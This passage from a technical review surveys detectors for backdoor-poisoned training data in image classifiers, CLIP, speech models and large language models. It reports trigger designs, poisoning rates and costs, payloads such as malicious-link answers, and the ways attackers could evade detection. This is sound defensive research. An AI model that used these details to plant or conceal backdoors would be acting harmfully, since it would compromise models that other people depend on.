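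Luo and colleagues' final success rates of around 10% look high next to the rates below 1% that Yang and colleagues achieved by retraining after SCR. If Luo and colleagues counted triggered images that already belong to the target class, a network without a backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, since one test image in ten comes from that class. They compare their rates to random guessing but do not state whether they excluded those images.

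Some of the removal counts are hard to reconcile with the results. The all-to-all attack poisoned 5,000 images and LABOR removed 4,732, so even if every removed image was poisoned, 268 poisoned images remained. If false alarms were as common as in the first row, nearly all the poisoned images remained. Luo and colleagues report the total number of removed images but not how many were poisoned, so readers cannot calculate a TPR or an FPR.

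The method cannot detect clean-label attacks, in which the cluster and the classifier indicate the same class. It should also miss some mislabeled examples when classes are similar, because a dog that clusters with the cats would not look suspicious when its label is "cat". Luo and colleagues did not test FLIP or any other attack that alters only labels.

### Confusion training

Attackers who know which test a defender will use can make poisoned and benign samples harder to separate in latent space. But the defender controls training and can try to restore the separation.

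Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that most detectors give up this advantage. Defenders who use these detectors train a network in the ordinary way, which lets the attack work as planned, and then look for traces of it. Confusion training, which appeared earlier as a baseline for SCR and FLARE, instead trains a network to do badly at its ordinary task but keep the backdoor. The network's accuracy does not matter because it is used only to find the poisoned samples.

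#### How it works

The defender first trains a network normally on the suspect data. Training then continues with two batches at every step. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels, and the other comes from a clean reference set with random wrong labels. If ℓ_s is the network's loss on the suspect batch and ℓ_c its loss on the mislabelled clean batch, the combined loss is

[ℓ_s + (λ − 1) ℓ_c] / λ.

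With λ = 10, for example, the mislabelled batch counts nine times as much as the suspect one.

The labels in the two batches conflict for ordinary content. Birds in the suspect data have the label "bird", but clean pictures of birds repeatedly appear with labels such as "truck" and "frog", so the network loses its ability to connect the appearance of birds with the right label. No clean picture contains the grey pixel, so no clean label conflicts with the association between that pixel and "bird".

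The defender draws new wrong labels at every step, because the network could memorise fixed ones while still fitting the suspect data. Excluding the correct label also pushes accuracy on benign samples below random guessing. The reference images don't need labels, because the network from the first stage is accurate enough on clean images to supply them.

After each round, the defender drops a share of the suspect samples with the highest losses, which are mostly benign, and repeats the process on the rest. Each round concentrates the poison and makes the backdoor easier to learn. At the end, the defender flags a sample if the network still predicts its given label. To reduce false alarms, the defender applies this rule only to classes that a statistical test similar to SCAn's identifies as possible targets.

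#### Results with low poisoning rates

Qi and colleagues tried to use the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. With 2,000 clean reference images, confusion training detected at least 96.0% of the poisoned samples from each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and at least 94.2% from each of nine attacks on German traffic signs. It wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean samples. The hardest cases were three attacks designed to hide poison in latent space.

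| Dataset and attack | Activation Clustering, TPR / FPR | SCAn, TPR / FPR | SPECTRE, TPR / FPR | Confusion training, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 0% / 4.5% | 0% / 1.6% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 0% / 2.8% | 0% / 2.0% | 77.8% / 2.0% | 96.0% / 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 0% / 3.6% | 0% / 1.6% | 90.2% / 2.0% | 96.2% / 3.5% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 99.5% / 9.6% | 100% / 2.6% | 0% / 5.5% | 98.5% / 2.4% |
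| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 0% / 4.1% | 0% / 0.8% | 0% / 3.7% | 94.2% / 2.6% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0.8% | 0% / 3.5% | 98.3% / 1.6% |

Against TaCT, SPECTRE performs better than SCAn on CIFAR-10 but worse on traffic signs, so someone who tested on only one of these datasets would choose the worse defense for the other.

If 0.3% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, or 150 images, a false positive rate of 3.5% would wrongly flag about 1,750 clean images. On unpoisoned data, the detector flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of the traffic signs.

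Retraining on the filtered data lowered the attack success rate below 5% in every case. The same experiments again show that a detection score can predict this outcome poorly. When the trigger was a picture blended into traffic-sign images, Spectral Signatures caught 93.7% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 72.9% of the time. Against Adap-Patch on the same dataset, it caught only 64.7%, yet the success rate fell from 53.4% to 10.2%. The amount of poison a backdoor needs depends on the attack, so no single TPR is high enough for all of them.

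The method also worked on larger datasets. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images and 1% poisoning, its TPR was at least 99.5% and its FPR was 0.1% against three attacks. Qi and colleagues suggest that a task this large is harder to memorise, which makes it easier to stop the network from fitting the benign images. They then trained a much larger network on data filtered by a small one, and none of the three backdoors worked. On a malware dataset with 600,000 samples, the TPR was at least 99.8% and the FPR was 3.0%.

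#### What it needs

The main requirement is clean data. With 250 reference images instead of 2,000, the FPR on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21.4%, and the TPR against Adap-Patch fell to 84.3%. A smaller reference set covers less of the variety among benign images, so the network can still fit many of those outside the set. Even so, the retrained networks kept at least 91.7% clean accuracy, and attack success rates were at most 5.2%.

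The size of the reference set may help to explain the weaker results that Yang and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 with 300 clean images.

Confusion training was reliable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues describe as harder to train. A defender can avoid this problem by filtering the data with one network and training another on what remains.

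Confusion training assumes that the network can still learn the backdoor after it stops recognizing ordinary content. This is doubtful when the target class depends on the true class. Qi and colleagues tested one all-to-all attack at 1% poisoning and detected 86.6% of the poisoned samples, after which the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time. In the *FLARE* experiments, which poisoned 10% of the data, confusion training missed most of the poisoned samples from such attacks. Triggers that add nothing unusual to the image are also difficult. When the trigger was a rotation of the image, confusion training detected 83.6% of the poisoned samples.

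FLIP should be even harder for confusion training to detect, because its poisoned images contain no trigger. A mislabelled dog photo is otherwise an ordinary dog photo, so training on randomly labelled dog photos would disrupt whatever the network had learned about it. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Dey and Islam tested confusion training against FLIP.

Confusion training comes with no guarantee, and Qi and colleagues expect that stronger attacks could challenge it.

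### How test conditions shape reported accuracy

The reversal between SCAn and SPECTRE is one example of a wider problem. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences of every kind, including many that do not look for poisoned samples. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences on security and AI between 2018 and 2025.

More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most of the attacks used false labels and visible triggers, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

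Abad and colleagues also ran their own tests with 16 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20% and included unpoisoned data. Of more than 3,000 experiments, 2,798 succeeded, taking over 170 days of computing time.

#### Two defences on CIFAR-100

Two of the tested defences appear elsewhere in the literature on grouping training data. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures.

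| Poisoning rate | Spectral Signatures | Incompatibility Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.4% | 55.9% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

Incompatibility Clustering reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in most of its original tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In this comparison, it failed even against a simple patch trigger, which still worked 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100.

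The trend for Spectral Signatures is what we would expect from the share of poison in the target class, since with false labels poison already makes up half of that class at a poisoning rate of 1%. But attack success rates without a defence also tend to rise with the amount of poison, and the averages include one clean-label attack, so this calculation cannot explain the exact figures.

#### Datasets, settings and chance

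A defence's performance on one dataset did not reliably predict its performance on another. Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of 66–80%. On CIFAR-100, however, its clean accuracy was only 9–13%. Several defences that did well on MNIST severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet or did not finish within ten hours.

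Some defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on the defence. It was 69.1% with Spectral Signatures, which always removes samples. Most of the papers in the review do not discuss unpoisoned data, although a defender who screens every dataset would often encounter it.

Chance also affects the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack on CIFAR-100 ten times, and the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. A ranking based on single runs could easily change if the runs were repeated.

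Abad and colleagues left every defence at its default settings, which is realistic because a defender who does not know the attack cannot tune them. They acknowledge, however, that this probably made several defences look weaker than they are. For example, a cut-off chosen for ten classes may be quite wrong for a hundred.

Their experiments also did not include the newer detectors SPECTRE, SCAn, Beatrix and confusion training. Of the 16 they tested, only Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned training samples in a trained network's latent representations.

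## Evidence from image–text, speech and language models

Most of the detectors described so far sort the training data by label and look for poison inside the target class. Many newer datasets have no class labels. A collection of web pictures may have a different caption for nearly every picture, and a dataset for fine-tuning a language model pairs each question with free text. Without a target class, the defender has nothing to split, and the contaminated fraction has no clear meaning. The poison can also be a far smaller share of the data than in most experiments on CIFAR-10.

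### Training samples for CLIP

Contrastive language–image pretraining (CLIP) trains one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn captions into vectors in the same space. For a batch of N image–caption pairs, let s_jk be the similarity between image j and caption k, divided by a scaling factor that the model learns. The loss for image j is

−log [ exp(s_jj) / Σₖ exp(s_jk) ],

and a matching term compares each caption with all the images. Training therefore pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the others. To classify a new image, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest.

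In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) poisoned CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. They added a trigger to some of the images and gave them captions that mention bananas. Many of the dataset's links had expired, leaving 2.3 million image–caption pairs. Poisoning 0.01% of these, or about 230, was enough for a 100% attack success rate with a small patch as the trigger. They cite earlier research estimating that poisoning this share of a web dataset costs about $10, because an attacker can buy expired domains that the dataset still links to. Poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

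#### Measuring local density

CLIP places the patched images close together and far from the clean ones. Comparing every image with 2.3 million others would be too slow, so the detector compares each image with a random batch of 2,048. At 0.01% poisoning, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually clean and far away, which makes it an outlier.

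The simplest test, k-dist, scores an image q by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 by default. The neighbours can be images or captions. A second test, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares that distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours o:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o).

If the 16th nearest neighbour of q is 0.9 away and each neighbour's own 16th nearest neighbour is 0.3 away, q scores 3. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

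A third test, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension around o, which measures how quickly the number of points grows with the radius. Where the data fill m dimensions, tripling the radius takes in about 3ᵐ times as many points, so the same ratio of distances implies a larger difference in density when m is larger.

#### Detection results

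Huang and colleagues trained CLIP with two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares. The table gives the AUROC and the false positive rate at a cut-off that detects 95% of the poisoned examples.

| Encoder and attack | Poisoning rate | ASR | k-dist, AUROC / FPR | SLOF, AUROC / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 0.998 / 0.32% | 0.999 / 0.25% |
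| ResNet-50, blended picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.998 / 0.03% | 0.999 / 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.968 / 12.75% | 0.971 / 11.23% |
| ResNet-50, three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 0.985 / 5.85% | 0.987 / 4.36% |
| Transformer, patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.985 / 6.23% | 0.964 / 22.91% |
| Transformer, blended picture | 0.1% | 95.8% | 0.997 / 0.07% | 0.884 / 62.72% |
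| Transformer, clean-label patch | 0.07% | 19.0% | 0.692 / 84.17% | 0.715 / 79.08% |
| Transformer, three triggers with different targets | 0.1% | 36.2% | 0.783 / 68.86% | 0.862 / 56.07% |

In the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target.

Even with the excellent result in the first row, most flags would be false alarms. At an FPR of 0.25%, SLOF would flag about 5,750 benign images and 220 poisoned ones, so only one flag in 27 would be correct.

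The transformer results are weaker, and SLOF, the more elaborate test, does not always beat k-dist. When the trigger is a blended picture, k-dist separates the poisoned images almost perfectly, while SLOF would flag most of the benign data. The two worst results for k-dist come from attacks that mostly failed, so the model may have learned too little about the trigger to set those images apart. To avoid the problem, Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on the rest.

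The comparison with these tests could not include detectors that need class labels, but it did include three that work without them. One was the detection step of SafeCLIP, a training method designed to protect CLIP from poisoned data. Against the clean-label patch on ResNet-50, all three had an AUROC of at most 0.635, compared with 0.971 for SLOF. Isolation forest, an ordinary outlier detector, reached 0.940, which suggests that samples with this patch are easy to find once the defender looks for outliers.

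The density tests took about 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors. Training the CLIP model that supplies the features took roughly another 100 processor-hours for each attack.

#### More poison and attackers who adapt

When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 5% with the patch trigger, k-dist and SLOF kept an AUROC of at least 0.998. At 10%, SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.630. A batch of 2,048 images contains about 205 poisoned ones at that rate, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can all be poisoned, and the image no longer looks isolated. Raising k from 16 to 256 restored the AUROC to nearly 1, probably because a neighbourhood of that size extends beyond the poisoned group.

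Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to give poisoned images low SLOF scores. SLOF still detected these images, with an AUROC of 1. They argue that the attacker can imitate normal density only relative to particular neighbours, while the defender draws different neighbours at random. This attacker controls training, so the test does not cover attackers who can change only the data. Those attackers could use several triggers with different targets, which made detection harder in the table.

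#### Retraining without the outliers

Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a ResNet-50 model from scratch on the rest. The attack success rate fell to at most 0.6% for seven of the nine attacks. It was 9.6% for a colour-filter trigger and 15.0% for the three triggers with different targets. Adding a second training objective, which uses similar images as extra training examples, lowered every rate to 0.3% or less.

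For the patch attack, this filter discards about 230,000 pairs to remove 230 poisoned ones, although discarding 1% was enough to disable that backdoor. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most about one percentage point. The models classified only about 17% of ImageNet images correctly before filtering, so this is weak evidence of how much accuracy a stronger model would lose. The loss may have been small partly because many of the discarded pairs were useless. The top-ranked images included web placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

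#### An unintentional backdoor in CC3M

Using the same ranking, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar images in the original, unpoisoned CC3M that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that was enough for the patch attack.

To check whether models had learned these images as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would move any image towards that caption. This tests whole models, whereas the density ranking tests training samples. When they added the resulting patterns to ImageNet pictures, 92.4% matched the cake caption in their own CC3M model and 98.9% in a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP.

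Such a search can also produce a pattern that causes errors in a model with no backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran it twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of pictures. But the comparison was uneven because the cake search started from a real cake image and the shark searches started from random values. The link between the dataset and the public model is also indirect, because OpenCLIP trained that model on CC12M, a larger collection, and Huang and colleagues counted the cake images only in CC3M.

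They call the backdoor unintentional, and nothing suggests that an attacker planted it. It is a large-scale example of the problem Khaddaj and colleagues described, in which an ordinary feature of the data acts as a trigger. Removing the cake images could still make sense, because a model that gives the same caption to every picture with a cake pattern is unreliable whatever the cause.

### Test inputs to CLIP

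Captions are another source of structure, because many different sentences can describe the same picture. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure in a method called Subspace Detection, which screens the images users give to a trained model rather than the training set.

A benign picture of a banana should lie near "a photo of a banana" and near paraphrases such as "a picture showing a banana". Song and colleagues call this deep benign matching. They find that a triggered picture of a dog lies near the attacker's target caption but far from its paraphrases, which they call shallow malicious matching. The dog has none of the visual features that bananas share, so only the learned link between the trigger and the caption places the picture near that caption.

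For each test image, the method finds the predicted caption and collects sentences with the same meaning. The vectors of these sentences define a low-dimensional subspace. The method then searches this subspace for the region that best separates benign from triggered images and measures how far the test image lies from that region, where a large distance indicates a trigger.

Song and colleagues report that this method outperforms existing detectors against recent attacks and works on several image datasets. The separation may depend on how the attacker writes the captions. If the poisoned images came with dozens of phrasings of "a photo of a banana", the model could learn to connect the trigger with all of them, and the match would no longer be shallow.

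A defender might adapt the idea to training data by comparing each image with paraphrases of its caption. But web captions are often vague or wrong, so many benign images might lie far from any paraphrase of their caption.

### Training samples for speech models

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) applied a class-based test to a model that can transcribe a speech recording and predict the speaker's gender, age and emotion. The model uses a small network to connect WavLM, a speech encoder, to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

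The trigger was the click of a typewriter key, lasting 220 milliseconds. Each attack changed the labels for only one task, giving recordings with the click the emotion "angry", the gender "female", the age 25, or the transcript "This is a malicious sentence." The transcription attack poisoned 5% of the data and needed the click to repeat throughout the recording. The other three attacks poisoned 7.5%. All four had success rates of at least 93.7%.

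#### Splitting by gender instead of poison

Fortier and colleagues then applied Activation Clustering, which splits a class in two with k-means, to the encoder's representations of the training recordings. Two of the tasks have no fixed classes, so the researchers had to create substitutes. For transcription, they combined 10,000 benign recordings with 500 poisoned ones. For age, they grouped the recordings of everyone labelled between 18 and 32 with the poisoned recordings.

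The two-cluster test failed on all four tasks. In three of them, it separated men from women. In the age experiment, one cluster was 98% male but only 35% poisoned. A split by gender would have found the poisoned recordings in the gender experiment, because they were male voices labelled "female", but the clusters did not follow gender there.

The failure fits the earlier calculation of how k-means splits data. Separating the poison reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)d², where d is the distance between the poisoned and benign means. If half the speakers are women, separating the sexes reduces it by 0.25g², where g is the distance between the male and female means. The poisoned fraction ε was about 4.8% in the transcription experiment, so k-means would separate the poison rather than the sexes only if d were more than 2.3 times g.

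Poisoned recordings can differ greatly from clean ones in a model's feature space and still go undetected. Fortier and colleagues compared the encoder's features for 100 test recordings with and without the trigger click. Under the transcription attack, the two versions formed distinct groups, but k-means with two clusters failed to detect the poisoned recordings in the training data.

With four clusters, most of the poison fell into a single cluster in every task. Fortier and colleagues arrived at four by trial and error, which a defender without knowledge of the poison could not do. The defender would also have to pick the right cluster out of the four. In the "angry" class, 84% of one benign cluster was recordings of "It's eleven o'clock", a sentence that 72 actors had recorded. This cluster could easily look suspicious because its members are so alike.

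Fortier and colleagues conclude that poisoned samples in multitask models are not directly separable from benign ones. The four-cluster result supports a narrower claim, that the split between poisoned and benign samples is not the strongest one in the data. They tested only Activation Clustering, and other methods might do better. CCA-UD and FLARE do not require the main split within a class to be the poisoned one, and SCAn and SPECTRE rescale the directions in which benign data vary most, such as gender.

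#### Backdoors in reused components

Even a perfect filter for training data may not protect a developer who downloads a poisoned encoder. Fortier and colleagues took an encoder from a poisoned speech model, froze it and trained the other two parts of the model on clean data. The emotion attack still worked on 63.5% of triggered recordings, though the transcription attack failed completely.

### Training samples for language models

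A language model produces text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so an attacker has to specify what it should write. In many attacks, the attacker trains the model to add a fixed sentence to its answer, so the poisoned responses in the training data resemble one another, whatever the questions were about.

#### RFTC

In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for this repetition. Their method, RFTC, clusters responses by their words rather than by the model's latent representations, but it relies on the same kind of group structure, in which poisoned samples are compact and benign samples are scattered. FLARE makes a similar assumption about activations.

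RFTC first gives each question to a small reference model and compares its answer with the training response. It splits the training response into sentences and calculates the share of each sentence's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the reference answer. The lowest share is the response's score. Suppose the response is "The meeting was called to order. Get out of my way!" and the reference model writes "The meeting was called to order at ten". All five word pairs in the first sentence match, but none of the four in the second do, so the score is zero. RFTC treats responses that score below 10% as suspicious.

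This filter catches nearly all the poison but also many benign samples, because a sentence has many correct translations. RFTC then turns each suspicious response into a vector of word frequencies that gives less weight to words common across all the responses. It clusters these vectors with k-means, choosing the number of clusters, up to ten, at the point where adding more brings little improvement. RFTC treats the cluster whose members lie farthest from their centre on average as benign and flags all the others.

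The experiments used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on two sets of Chinese–English translations and one set of questions and answers. The triggers, with their stated poisoning rates, were rare words (1%), pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh" (2%), and a particular sentence structure (5%). The first two attacks each used three triggers with different malicious sentences. The published F1 scores imply that the rates apply to each trigger separately, which would bring the totals to about 3%, 6% and 5%.

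| Dataset | TPR, rare words | TPR, interjections | TPR, sentence structure | ASR without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017, translation | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% | 90–92% |
| WMT18, translation | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 80–91% |
| CoQA, questions and answers | 96.1% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 88–99% |

The FPR was 0.0% in all nine cases, and so was the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the remaining data.

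Other results are less consistent. In one test of the rare-word attack on 10,000 translations, at a stated rate of 1%, the TPR was 65.4%. A separate test in what appear to be the same conditions gave 98.0%. The lower figure is close to two thirds, which is what we would expect if RFTC found only two of the three malicious sentences. That could happen if k-means used too few clusters and merged one poisoned group with the scattered benign responses.

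RFTC also cannot classify all the clusters as benign. On unpoisoned data, it flagged 4.7% of the IWSLT translations, 0.04% of the WMT translations and 9.4% of the question-answering samples. A defender therefore cannot use the zeros in the main experiments to predict how much of a clean dataset RFTC will flag.

The reference model can be small. One with 78 million parameters flagged 14.9% of benign translations in the first step, only slightly more than the 13.8% flagged by one with 610 million. The reference model can even contain a backdoor, as long as its malicious output differs from that of the backdoor in the training data. But the comparison requires questions with predictable answers, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of open-ended answers remains difficult.

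An attacker can also vary the output. If a backdoor makes a model subtly biased about a politician, the poisoned responses don't have to repeat any sentence, so they could be as scattered as the benign ones.

#### GradSentry

Clustering requires enough poisoned samples to form a group, and some clustering methods also assume this group is the smaller one. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by scoring each training sample on its own. Like AGPD, it computes the score from a gradient, but it does not compare gradients between samples.

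For each sample, the defender calculates how a small change in each weight of the model's output layer would change the loss. This layer converts the model's internal representation into a score for every word fragment, or token, in the vocabulary. The gradient has the form

G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ,

where t runs over positions in the text. Here pₜ contains the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, yₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the latent representation at that position. To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns.

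It then finds the matrix's 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along different directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the sample's score is the normalised entropy

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

A gradient with a single non-zero singular value scores 0, one with two equal values scores 0.25, and one with sixteen equal values scores 1. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher, because the model has to learn the ordinary task and the trigger's effect at the same time, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

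GradSentry's cut-off depends on the rest of the dataset. The method fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, finds one peak near 0 and another near 1, and places the cut-off at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the method uses 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four question-answering datasets, poisoning 10% of the samples. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. In every attack, the poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The second column below is calculated from the published F1 scores.

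| Dataset | Poisoned samples found | Flags that were correct | Samples kept when none were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 54–58% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | over 99% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 95% | 99.4% |

No attack worked after fine-tuning on data filtered by GradSentry. On WebQA, however, GradSentry flagged roughly 250 to 300 of the 3,060 benign samples. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters the gradients and flags the smaller group, missed about 11% of the poisoned samples in WebQA but flagged almost no benign ones. The attacks also failed completely after GraCeFul filtering, so GradSentry's higher detection rate brought no measured benefit.

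GradSentry has a clearer advantage when most samples are poisoned. It found every poisoned sample at overall poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Above 50%, its average F1 score was 98.8%, while GraCeFul's was 50% or less. At rates of 5% and below, GradSentry's average F1 fell to 82.4%, because the same false alarms made up a larger share of the flagged samples.

##### What the score may be measuring

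Each position in the text adds one rank-one term to G. If the loss covers just the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer gives G at most two non-zero singular values, and the answer's score cannot exceed 0.25. The poisoned answers all contain an extra phrase of several tokens. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers in datasets where benign answers are mostly short. This could also explain the false alarms on WebQA if some of its questions have long lists of correct answers.

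Zhao and colleagues tested an attack that adds ordinary instructions to the prompt and keeps 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious phrase. GradSentry still found all the poisoned samples, but these samples still ended with the same phrase, so the test does not distinguish the two explanations. A comparison with benign answers of equal length would distinguish them, as would an attack that replaces one short answer with another.

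The automatic cut-off is another weak point. With gradients from one of the middle layers, it flagged essentially the whole dataset, although the best possible cut-off would have given an F1 score of 95.4%. The default of 0.7 will also not suit every model, because the best cut-off for the output layer ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia.

GraCeFul's false positive rate also differs between the two papers. On CoQA with rare-word triggers, it found all the poison in both, but Zhao and colleagues measured a rate of zero, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured 20.0%. The latter's attack used three malicious sentences instead of one, and GraCeFul is built on the assumption that all the poison forms a single group.

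### Groups of inputs to language models

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, study more broadly how attacks change the arrangement of latent representations. They compare large groups of inputs given to trained models and do not search a training set for poisoned data.

They use persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points at every scale. The method joins any two points that lie within a distance r of each other, and fills in a triangle whenever all three of its corners are joined. As r grows, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the value of r at which each change happens.

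Four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At r = 1, they connect into a single piece that forms a loop. At r = 1.41, the diagonals join, which fills the square with triangles and ends the loop. The loop lasts for 0.41. Doubling the side length doubles both values of r and how long the loop lasts.

#### Topological compression

Fay and colleagues studied six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of their data come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a document the model reads. This attack does not need a backdoor. To create backdoors, they fine-tuned two of the models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password.

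One study of six language models took the representation of the last token in every prompt at each layer. It drew 64 groups of 4,096 prompts with hidden instructions and 64 groups without, and summarised the shape of each group's representations in 41 numbers. A simple classifier using a selection of these numbers told the two kinds of group apart with 100% accuracy in all six models.

In the groups with hidden instructions, points merged at greater distances, and there were fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression because the structure is simpler, although the points are more spread out. Two of the models reversed part of this pattern in their last layer, and in the 70-billion-parameter model the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others. Fay and colleagues report the same pattern for the two backdoored models,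 which are a small basis for a claim about backdoors in general.

The perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the classifier's training and test groups almost certainly shared prompts. The dataset contains about 62,000 prompts, so 64 groups of 4,096 must reuse the same prompts many times.

#### Why this is not yet a filter

Each group in these experiments contained only one kind of prompt, and the classifier was trained on labeled groups. A defender has a single mixed dataset without those labels. At 1% poisoning, a random group of 4,096 samples would include about 41 poisoned ones, and their effect on the overall shape might be too small to notice. Even if the defender could identify a suspicious group, they could not tell from the summary which samples to remove.

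Fay and colleagues also computed a shape for each prompt by plotting every neuron's activation at one layer against its activation at the next. In Mistral 7B, the average shapes differed between prompts with and without hidden instructions, and the difference tended to be largest in the layers with the most variation overall. A defender could use that variation to choose layers without labels. But a difference between averages does not give a detection rate, and the experiment tested hidden instructions in prompts to a trained model, not poisoned training data.

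Simpler methods could separate individual prompts when labels were available. In Mistral 7B, a linear classifier trained on 1,000 prompts of each kind reached 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the deeper layers tested. The topological analysis describes how the two groups differ in shape. Using that description to score unlabelled training samples would be a separate step.
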